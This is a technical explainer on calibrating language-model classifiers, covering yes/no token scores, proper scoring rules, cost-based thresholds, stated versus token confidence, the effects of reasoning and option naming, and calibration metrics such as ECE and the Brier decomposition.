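# Calibration of Language-Model Classifiers: Why Yes/No Probabilities Go Wrong and How to Correct Them

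## Calibration and yes/no classification

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of answers. The simplest classifiers choose between two answers, such as whether or not a message breaks a rule, or whether or not a patient will develop diabetes. Many classifiers also return a probability with the answer. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. For example, of all the messages to which a calibrated classifier gives a 70% chance of breaking the rule, about 70% break it.

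The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, reproduces a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Fifteen of them put the chance of rain between 40% and 49%, and it rained after eight of those, or 53%. A single forecast of 45% can't be called wrong, because it is compatible with both rain and sunshine. The error shows only in the group, so checking calibration requires a fair number of cases with known outcomes.

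Companies and researchers now use large language models as classifiers for tasks such as content moderation. The models' probabilities are often poor, especially after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose models as moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. All six were overconfident, meaning that their average confidence was higher than their accuracy.

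### From next-token probabilities to a score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. To write text, a program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it and repeats the process. To classify text, a program can stop at the first step and compare the probabilities of the possible answers. Lecture slides from a Bryn Mawr College computer science course, *20 LLMs* (2025), illustrate this with a prompt that asks for the sentiment of "I like Jackie Chan" and breaks off just before the answer. The answer word with the higher probability is the classification.

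For a yes/no question it is common to keep the two answer tokens and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) does this with one token for "unsafe" and one for "safe". Written for yes and no, with L_yes and L_no as the two logits, the formula is

score = exp(L_yes) / (exp(L_yes) + exp(L_no))

The result lies between 0 and 1, like a probability, but it is safer to call it a score until someone has compared it with outcomes.

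The score can also be expressed as log-odds, which is useful because most corrections to scores are simple operations on the log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), with the natural logarithm, and for the score above they equal L_yes − L_no. Scores of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 have log-odds of −2.94, 0 and 2.94. The log-odds scale stretches differences near 0 and 1, so going from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 1.65, while going from 0.50 to 0.54 adds only 0.16. This is reasonable because the first change cuts the stated chance of being wrong to a fifth and the second hardly alters it.

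To act on a score, a system needs a threshold, and it treats any score at or above that threshold as a yes. Its errors are either false positives (flagging a harmless message) or false negatives (missing a message that breaks the rule).

### Calibration and discrimination in a worked example

In this invented, simplified example, a language-model classifier reads 1,000 messages and gives each message one of three scores. People then read all the messages and decide which ones break the rule.

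| Score | Messages | Break the rule | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 80 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 500 | 10 | 0.02 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 0.30 |

The base rate, meaning the share of positive cases in the data on which the classifier is at work, is 30%. The mean score is 43%. Formally, a classifier is calibrated if, for every value p that it gives,

P(Y = 1 | score = p) = p

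where Y is 1 for a message that breaks the rule and 0 for one that does not. This classifier fails the condition in every row, and always by scoring too high.

The classifier is still good at ranking positive cases above negative ones, an ability called discrimination. Messages with a high score break the rule far more often than messages with a low one. A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen offending message has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. Here that chance is 0.88. It remains 0.88 if the observed frequencies 0.70, 0.40 and 0.02 replace the three scores, because the order of the messages does not change.

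Calibration and accurate ranking can each occur without the other. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) point out in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* that a classifier that gives every case the base rate is perfectly calibrated. In the example, it would give 0.30 to all 1,000 messages, and 30% of them do break the rule. But it wouldn't help a moderator decide which messages to remove. A classifier that gives 0.6 to every offending message and 0.4 to every harmless one ranks them perfectly and makes no errors at a threshold of 0.5, but its probabilities are badly calibrated because every message given 0.6 breaks the rule.

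Real classifiers show both patterns in milder form. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) says that naive Bayes, an old and simple text classification method, gives probabilities much too close to 0 or 1 but mostly ranks the cases correctly. OLMo-2-7B, one of Hu's moderators, comes closer to the opposite pattern. Of the five models in the main ranking, it had the lowest expected calibration error, a common summary of the gap between stated and observed frequencies, so anyone choosing a moderator by that measure alone would have chosen it. But it missed 54% of the harmful items, more than any of the others, and its confidence was a poor guide to which of its answers were wrong.

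### Log loss, the Brier score and propriety

Since neither property is enough, it helps to have a single penalty that responds to both. Two are standard. For one case with score s and outcome y (1 or 0), they are

Brier score = (s − y)²

log loss = −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)]

and one averages them over the cases. Lower is better. (Brier's original definition from 1950 adds up the squared errors for both answers and so comes out twice as large.)

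What recommends these two formulas over others is that nobody can lower the expected penalty by misstating the probability. Take one message whose true probability of breaking the rule is 0.7. With probability 0.7 the outcome is 1 and the Brier score is (1 − s)²; with probability 0.3 the outcome is 0 and the score is s². The expected penalty is therefore

0.7(1 − s)² + 0.3s² = 0.21 + (s − 0.7)²

The second term is zero only at s = 0.7, so stating 0.7 gives the minimum average loss, 0.21. Stating 0.5 gives an average loss of 0.25, and stating 0.95 gives about 0.27. The remaining 0.21 comes from uncertainty about the message's outcome, and no choice of s removes it.

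By contrast, training or selecting classifiers by absolute error, |s − y|, rewards overconfidence. The expected error for the same message is 0.7 − 0.4s, which falls as s rises, so the best strategy is to state 1.

A scoring rule that assigns penalties is proper if stating the true probability always gives the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if no other probability does as well. The Brier score and log loss are both strictly proper. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that counting errors at a threshold of 0.5 is proper but not strictly proper, because it doesn't distinguish between probabilities on the same side of the threshold. For the message above, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 would receive the same penalty.

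Log loss differs from the Brier score mainly in how heavily it penalizes confident mistakes. In the 0.7 case, the expected log loss is 0.61 for stating 0.7, 0.93 for stating 0.95, and infinite for stating 1. A moderator that answered 0.5 to everything would have a log loss of 0.69 on any set of items. In Hu's results, all six general-purpose models did worse than that, with values from 0.73 to 2.44, even though the best of them classified 86% of the items correctly. Their rankings were informative, but their stated probabilities were bad enough to more than offset this in the log loss.

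### Where the threshold comes from

A threshold of 0.5 is a habit, and it is right only if the two errors are equally bad. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and let correct answers cost nothing. If a message breaks the rule with probability p, then acting on yes has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_FP, and acting on no has an expected cost of p·C_FN. Yes is the better choice when

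(1 − p)C_FP ≤ p·C_FN

and solving for p gives the threshold

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative, t is 0.8. If a false negative is four times as bad, t is 0.2, and the system should act even on some messages that are probably harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank that declines a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. Medicine has long used the same rule in the form harm/(harm + benefit), where harm is what treatment does to a healthy patient and benefit is what it does for a sick one.

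The costs of different outcomes should all be measured from the same baseline. Elkan criticises a well-known credit dataset whose cost matrix assigns 5 to lending to a customer who defaults, 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 to refusing one who would have defaulted. A refusal leaves the bank with the same money in either case, so the two refusal costs should be equal. The 1 is a forgone profit and the 5 is an actual loss, so they are measured from different baselines.

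The derivation uses the true probability p, which nobody knows, but a calibrated score can take its place. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that, for someone who sees only a calibrated score, comparing it with t is the best possible strategy. An uncalibrated score has no such guarantee. If false positives and misses are equally bad, t is 0.5. Using the raw scores, the system in the example flags the top two groups and makes 90 + 120 false positives and 10 misses, or 220 errors. Using the observed frequencies instead, it flags only the top group and makes 90 false positives and 80 + 10 misses, or 180 errors.

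Miscalibration does harm only when it puts a score on the wrong side of the threshold, so the amount of harm depends on the threshold. At t = 0.8, with a loss of 1 for a miss and 4 for a false positive, using the raw scores still means flagging the top group, for a total loss of 450. The group's observed frequency of 0.70 is below the threshold, so it is better to flag nothing, which gives 300 misses and a loss of 300. At t = 0.2, the raw scores and the observed frequencies lead to the same decisions.

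One could also leave the scores alone and try thresholds on labelled data until the total cost is lowest. In the example, any threshold above 0.60 and up to 0.95 gives the 180 errors. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) note in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that such a search amounts to recalibrating the scores and then applying the cost formula. Silva Filho and colleagues stress that the search has to start again whenever the costs change, whereas one good correction of the scores serves every threshold.

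Telling a model how bad each kind of error is may not reliably make it adjust its yes/no answers correctly. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested four models on the records of 768 patients, some of whom later developed diabetes. The prompt stated how much worse one error was than the other, at 11 different ratios and in three phrasings. Answers should shift towards "high risk" as misses become worse and towards "low risk" as false alarms do. They moved in the right direction on both sides, and in the right order, in only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing. The models' internal activations contained information about each patient's risk that was about as accurate as conventional statistical classifiers. On this evidence, it is safer to ask the model for a probability and apply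 the threshold outside the model.

The cost formula also connects proper scoring rules to the cost of a classifier's decisions. Flores and colleagues describe an older result that the Brier score is proportional to this cost averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1 with equal weight, and that log loss is a similar average with more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1. Accuracy uses only the threshold implied by equal costs for false positives and false negatives. In their survey of 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024, accuracy was the most common measure at two conferences, and proper scoring rules were rare at all three.

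### Uses that need probabilities and uses that need only a ranking

Acting at a cost-based threshold requires real probabilities, and so does sending doubtful cases to a person, at least when the reviewer's time has a cost. Suppose each error costs 1, a review costs 0.2 and the reviewer is always right. A message is then worth reviewing if its probability lies between 0.2 and 0.8. If we use the raw scores, only the middle group goes to review, the 90 harmless messages in the top group stay flagged, and the total cost is 140. If we use the observed frequencies, the top group is reviewed as well and the total falls to 110.

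When reviewers can check only a fixed number of cases, the order of the cases matters more than the exact probabilities. Hu simulated sending the least confident half of each model's answers to a reviewer and measured the error rate on the rest. It fell from 17% to 8% for Gemma-2-9B, but only from 32% to 25% for OLMo-2-7B. Making all of a model's answers proportionally less confident could not change either result, because it preserves their order. The scores must still correctly rank the answers by how likely they are to be wrong. In the example, 0.95 and 0.05 are equally far from 0.5 and look equally safe, but acting on the first is wrong 30% of the time and acting on the second 2%.

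Estimating how common something is depends directly on the scores' values. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) measures the fraction of all views at Pinterest that go to content breaking a given policy, which is hard because violations are often rare. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (Xu, Paek and colleagues, 2026), also from Pinterest, estimates prevalence for every arm of every experiment. Fresh labelling would be too slow and expensive for this, so the method calibrates a cheaper signal against reference labels. If scores are calibrated, their mean estimates the base rate. In the example, the raw mean is 43%, but the true rate is 30%. Counting the messages that score above 0.5 would give an even worse estimate of 50%.

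Calibration also puts different measurements on one scale, so they can be combined. Suppose users report offending messages three times as often as harmless ones, and reports are otherwise unrelated to the score. A report then multiplies the odds by three, which adds 1.10 to the log-odds. For a message in the middle group, where the true frequency is 0.40, a report raises the probability to 0.67. Starting from the raw score of 0.60 would give 0.82, and a system with a threshold of 0.8 would wrongly act on the message.

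Some tasks don't need calibrated probabilities. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) observes that if the threshold is known in advance and will never move, a classifier only has to put each case on the correct side of it. Where there is a quota, such as a fixed number of intensive-care beds, Flores and colleagues recommend measures of ranking. A moderation team that can read 300 messages a day should read the highest-scoring ones first, and it will find the same 210 offending messages whether the classifier scores those 300 at 0.95 or 0.70.

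## Getting a probability out of a language model

The score in the examples so far compares the probabilities of two answer tokens. Other methods prompt the model to state a probability in words, ask it the same question many times, train a small classifier on its internal activations, or use a newer kind of model that returns probabilities and writes no text. These methods need different kinds of access to the model, and they can give very different numbers for the same message.

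### Reading the answer token

The prompt has to end exactly where the answer should begin. The program also has to know which tokens to look up, because most vocabularies contain several for each answer, such as "Yes", "yes" and versions of both with a leading space. Suppose that one message gives these invented probabilities:

| Spelling | Yes | No | Score from this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalised, leading space | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
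| Capitalised, no space | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Lower case, leading space | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| All three | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.73 |

A program that checks only one spelling could return anything from 0.68 to 0.90. Adding up the probabilities of each answer's spellings before dividing is better, and gives 0.66/(0.66 + 0.24) = 0.73. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) handles the answers True and False this way.

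*Mind the Gap* (2025) measured the effect of the leading space on multiple-choice questions, where the answers are letters. In tests of 15 models, the token that includes the space gave higher accuracy than the bare letter, in one case by more than 11 percentage points. It also usually gave a lower expected calibration error. For Gemma 3 4B, that error on one benchmark was 7.4% with the bare letter and 1.7% with the space.

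In the table, 0.90 of the probability goes to some form of yes or no. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this total the answer mass in *AnyJev Technical Report* and check it before accuracy. If it is close to zero, the model was not about to answer at that point, and the score is computed from two tiny probabilities. Their prompt for gpt-oss-20b stopped one marker too early, which gave an answer mass of 0.000. The chosen answers still looked plausible, so the mistake would have been easy to miss.

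One way to raise the answer mass is to write the start of the model's reply. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) adds the opening of a structured record, up to the quotation mark before the label, so the next token is almost certain to be "Safe" or "Unsafe".

Labels that span several tokens cause a further distortion, which "yes" and "no" are short enough to avoid. The program has to multiply the probabilities of the tokens, so long or unusual wording lowers the score. As a remedy, *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) describes dividing the label's log-probability by its number of tokens. The choice of what to score can greatly affect accuracy. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, had Qwen3.5-9B sort requests to a virtual assistant into 150 categories. It was right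 78% of the time when they scored short option codes and 11% when they scored the full descriptions.

### When the service hides token probabilities

Many commercial services return only text or give probabilities for only the most likely tokens. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) computes a score from the top 20 tokens and needs a fallback rule for when one of the two answers is not among them, which will often be when the model is most certain.

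When only the model's text output is available, the simplest method is to ask for an answer and the probability that it is correct. A "no" with 90% confidence then becomes a score of 0.10 for yes.

The probabilities that models state are coarse. Beyazit, Navaneet and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Fine-Grained Operating Points for Black-Box LLMs*, asked three models for probabilities on 11 yes/no datasets. Each model used only 16 to 23 different values, most of them ending in 0 or 5. The researchers suspect this comes from the human preference for round numbers in the training data. The token probabilities of one of the three, a Qwen model, took 41,671 different values.

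This limits the choice of threshold, because cases with the same score must get the same decision. If 300 out of 1,000 messages have a score of 0.95, no threshold can flag just 100 of them. Claude 3.0 Sonnet's stated values were so sparse that one could reliably adjust recall (the share of positive cases the system catches) only in steps of about 45 percentage points. Qwen's token probabilities allowed steps of about 3 points.

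Asking the model for finer-grained probabilities does not help much. More specific instructions raised the number of distinct values Qwen stated from 28 to 179, but the chance that it ranked a positive case above a negative one fell from 0.79 to 0.66. Beyazit and colleagues propose adding random noise to the stated values, with settings estimated from data. The noise breaks ties, so a system can get closer to a target such as a fixed false positive rate, but it adds no information about which of the tied cases are positive.

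Two decimal places may be enough if the model uses them. Rafe and Das measured the share of decisions a system could accept, starting with the most confident, while keeping errors to 5%. For the token scores of Qwen3.6-27B on one benchmark, the share was 42% both before and after they rounded the scores to two decimals.

Where a service shows the probabilities of the digits in a stated number, they provide a finer score. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) stops the reply after "0." and averages over the ten possible next digits:

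c = Σ P(d) · (d/10 + 0.05)

The 0.05 places each digit at the middle of its interval. Suppose 9 is the most likely digit for two messages, with probability 0.6 each time. For the first message, the remaining probability goes to 8 (0.3) and 7 (0.1), so c is 0.90. For the second, it all goes to 5, so c is 0.79. The model would most likely write a number starting with 0.9 in both cases.

Another method is to ask the same question n times with random sampling switched on and use the share of yes answers as the score. Ten samples allow only 11 possible scores. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the long-run share of yes answers, so if p is 0.7, the error is 0.14 with ten samples and 0.05 with a hundred. Beyazit and colleagues say that sampling methods need tens to hundreds of calls per case to give reasonably continuous scores. If the model answers immediately, the calls only estimate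 the token probability that the service does not report. Sampling is more useful when the model reasons first. In either case the share measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a model that wrongly answers yes every time still scores 1.

There are many variations, such as rewording the question between samples or measuring how similar the replies are in meaning. Mbacke and colleagues point out that almost all of them ignore the labelled examples that anyone deploying a model needs for testing anyway. For each new query, their method finds the most similar past queries and checks whether the model answered them correctly. A small classifier combines this record with the existing confidence scores to estimate the chance that the new answer is correct. The method consistently did better than the original scores, although the best type of classifier varied from task to task. It needs only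 the model's replies, so it also works with services that return nothing else.

### Probes, classification heads and decision models

Someone with access to the model's weights can get a probability from its internal activations instead of its answer. One way is to train a probe, a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that takes the activations as input. Researchers run labelled examples through the model, record the activations at some layer and fit the probe to the labels, leaving the language model unchanged. In Liu and colleagues' diabetes study, the activations held more information about risk than the answers did, which suggests why a probe can be worthwhile. Another option is a classification head, which replaces the model's output layer with one that has a single logit for each class. Developers usually train it together with the rest of the model.

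Probes and heads both need labelled examples for each new question, and their scores reflect the base rate of those examples. A probe trained on data with 50% positive cases will tend to give scores that are too high when only 5% of cases are positive.

Decision models are meant to keep the flexibility of a prompt without generating text. The request contains the input, a question and a list of allowed options, each with a name and a definition. The model returns a probability for every option. Jev, a hosted model from TypeSafe AI, introduced this interface, and several open models have copied it. Among the open models, Laya inserts a marker token at each option and turns the activations there into a single number, while decider-2b uses the logits of the answer letters, as one would with an ordinary language model. A softmax over the options then guarantees that the model can't return anything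 else, but the probabilities can still be wrong. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and TypeSafe AI does not disclose how it has rescaled them.

Ordinary language models can do much the same without extra training. In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle (2026) number the options in the prompt, start the reply with "Best answer: [" and compare the model's probabilities for the option numbers. Using this method on a public set of 231 decisions, Qwen3.5-4B had an accuracy of 81.4% and an expected calibration error of 0.057. Its accuracy was the same when it wrote out its answer.

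### Stated confidence against token probabilities

In 2023 Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in models tuned on human preferences. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) cites two later studies with different results. In one, token probabilities did better on less common questions, and in the other, agreement between samples did better than stated confidence.

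Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers read the token probability. Kim and Kang took short answers from five open models on four question-answering datasets. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they read its token probability. When that text was the bare question, the token probability ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 57% of the time, compared with 70% for stated confidence. When it was the prompt that had produced the answer, the token probability's figure rose to 76%. Changing the text also changed which method was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. It therefore makes sense to read the token probability in the context where the model gives its answer.

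Rafe and Das compared both methods on newer models. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) and the share of decisions that a system could accept with an error rate of at most 5%. "Workflow" is a set of 2,000 decisions about matters such as invoices and security alerts, and "intents" is the task with 150 categories.

| Model and method | ECE, workflow | ECE, intents | Accepted, workflow | Accepted, intents |
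|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, stated | 0.126 | 0.023 | 4% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, token | 0.061 | 0.044 | 42% | 86% |
| Gemma-4-31B, stated | 0.106 | 0.022 | 12% | 97% |
| Gemma-4-31B, token | 0.244 | 0.058 | 28% | 98% |
| Mistral-Small-24B, stated | 0.151 | 0.135 | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B, token | 0.112 | 0.055 | 8% | 41% |

Neither stated confidence nor token scores are always better calibrated. Stated confidence is clearly better calibrated for Gemma, whose token scores are extreme, with the top option getting a probability of at least 0.999 on 78% of the workflow decisions. But token scores let the system accept more decisions in all six comparisons, which means they better separate the safest answers from the rest. Some of the difference comes from badly formatted replies. Mistral often failed to produce readable output, and Qwen sometimes wrote the option's description along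 with its code, while Gemma almost never did either.

Chegini and colleagues saw the same weakness in stated confidence. When they allowed only 1% false positives, a threshold on the stated numbers caught no positive cases on several datasets. Stated confidence is also slower to obtain. In Rafe and Das's set-up, Gemma took 0.7 seconds to answer a workflow request through its token probabilities and 28 seconds to write out its probabilities. Token probabilities are usually the better starting point for anyone who can see them, provided that they then check and correct the calibration.

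### How reasoning before the answer changes the score

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The answer token then depends on the reasoning as well as on the message. If the reasoning ends with "so this breaks the rule", the next token will be yes with a probability near 1, however close the case was at the start. With r standing for a piece of reasoning,

P(yes | message) = Σ P(r | message) · P(yes | message, r)

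where the sum is over everything the model might write. A single run picks one r and shows only the last factor. Suppose that 70% of runs conclude yes and the final score is always 0.99 or 0.01. The average over many runs is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.70, but every single run looks almost certain.

Chegini and colleagues tracked the score during reasoning by cutting the reasoning off after each token and reading the score. For one harmless input, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99%. Reasoning improved accuracy overall, but wrong answers now had probabilities near 100%, so a strict threshold could no longer filter them out. When false positives were limited to 1%, a Llama-3-8B model they had fine-tuned to detect unsafe content caught 40.0% of it without reasoning and 13.8% with reasoning.

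Reasoning first also narrows the spread of a model's probabilities when it grades text. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025), GPT-4o rated replies with and without reasoning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of its probabilities over the possible grades was 0.10 without reasoning and 0.04 with it. When Llama-3.1-8B graded pairs of replies, the one people judged better got the higher average grade 79% of the time without reasoning and 73% with it.

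Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning improves the calibration of a model's stated confidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models were consistently better calibrated than similar models without reasoning. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) found worse calibration with reasoning when Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated how confident experts were in statements about the climate. The model overestimated the experts' confidence by 6 percentage points without reasoning and by 21 points with up to 384 tokens of reasoning.

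*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) also reports that longer reasoning increased calibration error, by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. But these figures come from questions that the models got wrong at every length of reasoning, where any increase in confidence increases the error, so they are weak evidence about questions in general. In Rafe and Das's more recent tests, reasoning barely changed the calibration error of Qwen3.6-27B's stated confidence on the workflow decisions (0.126 without reasoning, 0.129 with it).

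An alternative is to turn the reasoning off and read the probability directly from the answer token. Chegini and colleagues do this with reasoning models by inserting an empty reasoning section. Turning reasoning off can greatly reduce accuracy on difficult questions. Li and Wagle's 4B model was 81.4% accurate without reasoning and 94.8% accurate with it. In Chegini and colleagues' tests, combining the scores from both modes kept most of the advantages of each.

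Averaging the final scores from several reasoning runs approximates the sum in the formula above. This gets expensive, since even one reasoning run of Qwen3.6-27B cost Rafe and Das about ten times as much per decision as reading the token.

A probe is another option. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) used probes to detect reasoning errors in two versions of Qwen3-4B, one that reasons at length and one that does not. The probes worked equally well on both. A measure of uncertainty in the model's next-token probabilities did worse than chance on the version that reasons at length, because faulty passages scored as more certain than sound ones.

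The choice of confidence estimate also depends on its use. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence before reasoning estimates how likely the model is to solve the problem, while confidence afterwards concerns one particular answer. The earlier estimate may be enough to decide whether to send a question to a stronger model.

### Option order and option names

Scores also depend on how the prompt presents the options. Zhang and colleagues found that models favour yes over no regardless of the input, and favour certain positions in the list. On a yes/no task about prompt injection, which is text that tries to hijack an AI system, reversing the order of the two options changed an average of 18% of answers across eight models. With 20 options, the figure was about 33%. For a yes/no question, running both orders and averaging the log-odds makes the result independent of the order, though it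 did not reliably improve accuracy.

The probabilities also depend on which options the question offers. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) found that every option added to a question for Jev shifted the odds between the correct option and its closest rival. Adding "unclear" as a third choice to a yes/no moderation question may therefore change the odds between yes and no. Asking a separate yes/no question about each option avoided the shift, but accuracy fell by about nine points.

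The names of the options can have an even larger effect. In a typical request, "yes" might stand for "a person should look at this case" and "no" for "nobody needs to". Rafe and Das swapped the two words but kept the definitions, so a model that follows the definitions would now answer "no" when a person should look. On the workflow benchmark, the swap changed Jev's decision in 50.5% of cases, compared with 1.3% when a request was simply repeated. The chance that Jev ranked a positive case above a negative one fell from 0.89 to 0.31, so its ranking was mostly backwards, which no threshold can fix. On a task of predicting whether an online discussion will turn into personal attacks, the swap changed 97% of the decisions.

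*Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on 1,200 questions from the same benchmark but moved the definitions instead of the names. Jev changed its decision in 32.5% of cases and Laya in 77%. General-purpose models have the problem too. In Rafe and Das's test, Gemma-4-31B changed 17% of its workflow decisions, and Qwen3.6-27B and Mistral-Small-24B changed 40% to 49%. The four larger open decision models that started out as text generators changed only 4% to 7%.

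In practice, the risk comes from definitions that depart subtly from the plain meaning of "yes" or "no", for example when "yes" means that a message is acceptable, or when a rule has exceptions that only the definition mentions. Neutral names such as 0 and 1 largely solve this for Jev. In Sun and colleagues' test, they cut the share of changed decisions to about 2%, and random strings of letters and digits did equally well.

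However, neutral names can also lower accuracy. When Sun and colleagues gave Laya questions with three or more options and replaced the option names with letters, its accuracy dropped from 56% to 28%. In contrast, *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) cites a study of four open decision models by Azizi and colleagues, in which renaming the options to A and B raised accuracy by 15 points on one set of tasks. The effect of new names is hard to predict, so they are worth testing on labelled examples first.

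## Measuring calibration and the gain from a correction

Fitting a correction, choosing between candidate corrections, and testing the final choice should each use different labelled examples. Replacing the scores of the 1,000 example messages with the observed frequencies makes calibration perfect on those messages, even if the frequencies were flukes, so the benefit of the correction has to be measured on other messages. If labels are scarce, one can fit the correction on half of the examples, test it on the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. The test messages should come from the stream the classifier will work on, because a correction that suits one base rate may not suit another.

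### The reliability diagram

It is best to draw a reliability diagram before calculating any summary. The diagram groups the test cases by score and plots each group's mean score on the horizontal axis against its observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. In the example, all three points lie below the diagonal, so the scores are too high throughout. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, recommends placing each point at the group's mean score rather than the middle of its score range, which can be misleading when the cases cluster at one end.

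Each point also needs an error bar. The standard error formula for repeated sampling gives 0.026 for the 300 messages in the top group. That group's gap of 0.25 is more than nine times as large, so sampling error does not explain it. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a suggested minimum of 200 positive and 200 negative cases for a precise curve. At a base rate of 1%, finding 200 positives means labelling about 20,000 random messages.

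Sampling extra cases from the sparse score ranges reduces the labelling work, provided each case gets a weight that restores its range's true share. Rafe and Das (2026) did this in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* when they tested Jev on police crash reports. Because uneven weights reduce precision, their 2,416 judgments gave about as much precision as 1,265 equally weighted ones.

### ECE and the parts of the Brier score

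Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

ECE = Σ (n_k/n) · |s_k − o_k|

Here n_k is the number of cases in group k, s_k their mean score and o_k their observed frequency. The groups are usually called bins. The table shows the calculation of the example's ECE and two parts of its Brier score.

| Score | Share of messages | Observed frequency | Gap | Part of ECE | Part of reliability | Part of resolution |
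|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.019 | 0.048 |
| 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.000 | 0.039 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.30 | | 0.130 | 0.027 | 0.089 |

The ECE is 0.130, so the scores are off by 13 percentage points on average. The ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, so *ConfidenceBench* (2026) also reports the mean score minus the observed frequency over all cases, which is positive when scores are too high. In the example, this difference is 0.43 − 0.30 = 0.13, the same as the ECE, because all three gaps have the same sign.

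The Brier score of these messages is 0.148, and it splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the weighted average of the squared gaps, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is the weighted average of (o_k − o)², where o is the base rate. It is high when the classifier separates groups with very different frequencies. Uncertainty is o(1 − o), which depends only on the data. In the example, reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.027 − 0.089 + 0.210 = 0.148. The split is exact when all cases in a group have the same score and approximate otherwise.

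The split shows how much recalibration can achieve. A function that only maps old scores to new ones can't separate messages that share a score, so at best it reduces the reliability term to zero, which would lower the Brier score to 0.121. Any further gain must come from better discrimination, which takes a better prompt, more training or a stronger model. Someone who reports a much lower score from recalibration alone has probably tested it on too few messages or on the ones used for fitting.

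The uncertainty term is the Brier score of a constant forecast at the base rate, which makes it a natural baseline. The raw scores improve on this baseline by 30%, and perfectly recalibrated scores would improve on it by 42%. Brier scores are hard to interpret without the baseline. For example, if 1% of messages break the rule, a constant forecast of 0.01 has a Brier score of just 0.0099.

### Calibration slope and intercept

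Two further numbers describe the kind of miscalibration. They come from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of the score:

log-odds of a positive outcome = a + b · log(s/(1 − s))

For a calibrated classifier, the slope b is 1 and the intercept a is 0. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to the middle. With the slope at 1, a negative intercept means the scores are too high. The example has a slope of 0.73 and an intercept of −1.12. In a medical case from Van Calster and colleagues, a model of coronary artery disease had a slope of 0.63 and an intercept of −1.04 when researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. Its risk estimates were too high and too extreme.

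*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) fixes the slope at 1 when fitting the intercept, so that the intercept measures only whether the scores are too high or too low overall. In the example, this gives an intercept of −1.49 instead of −1.12, so a report should state which of the two conventions it uses.

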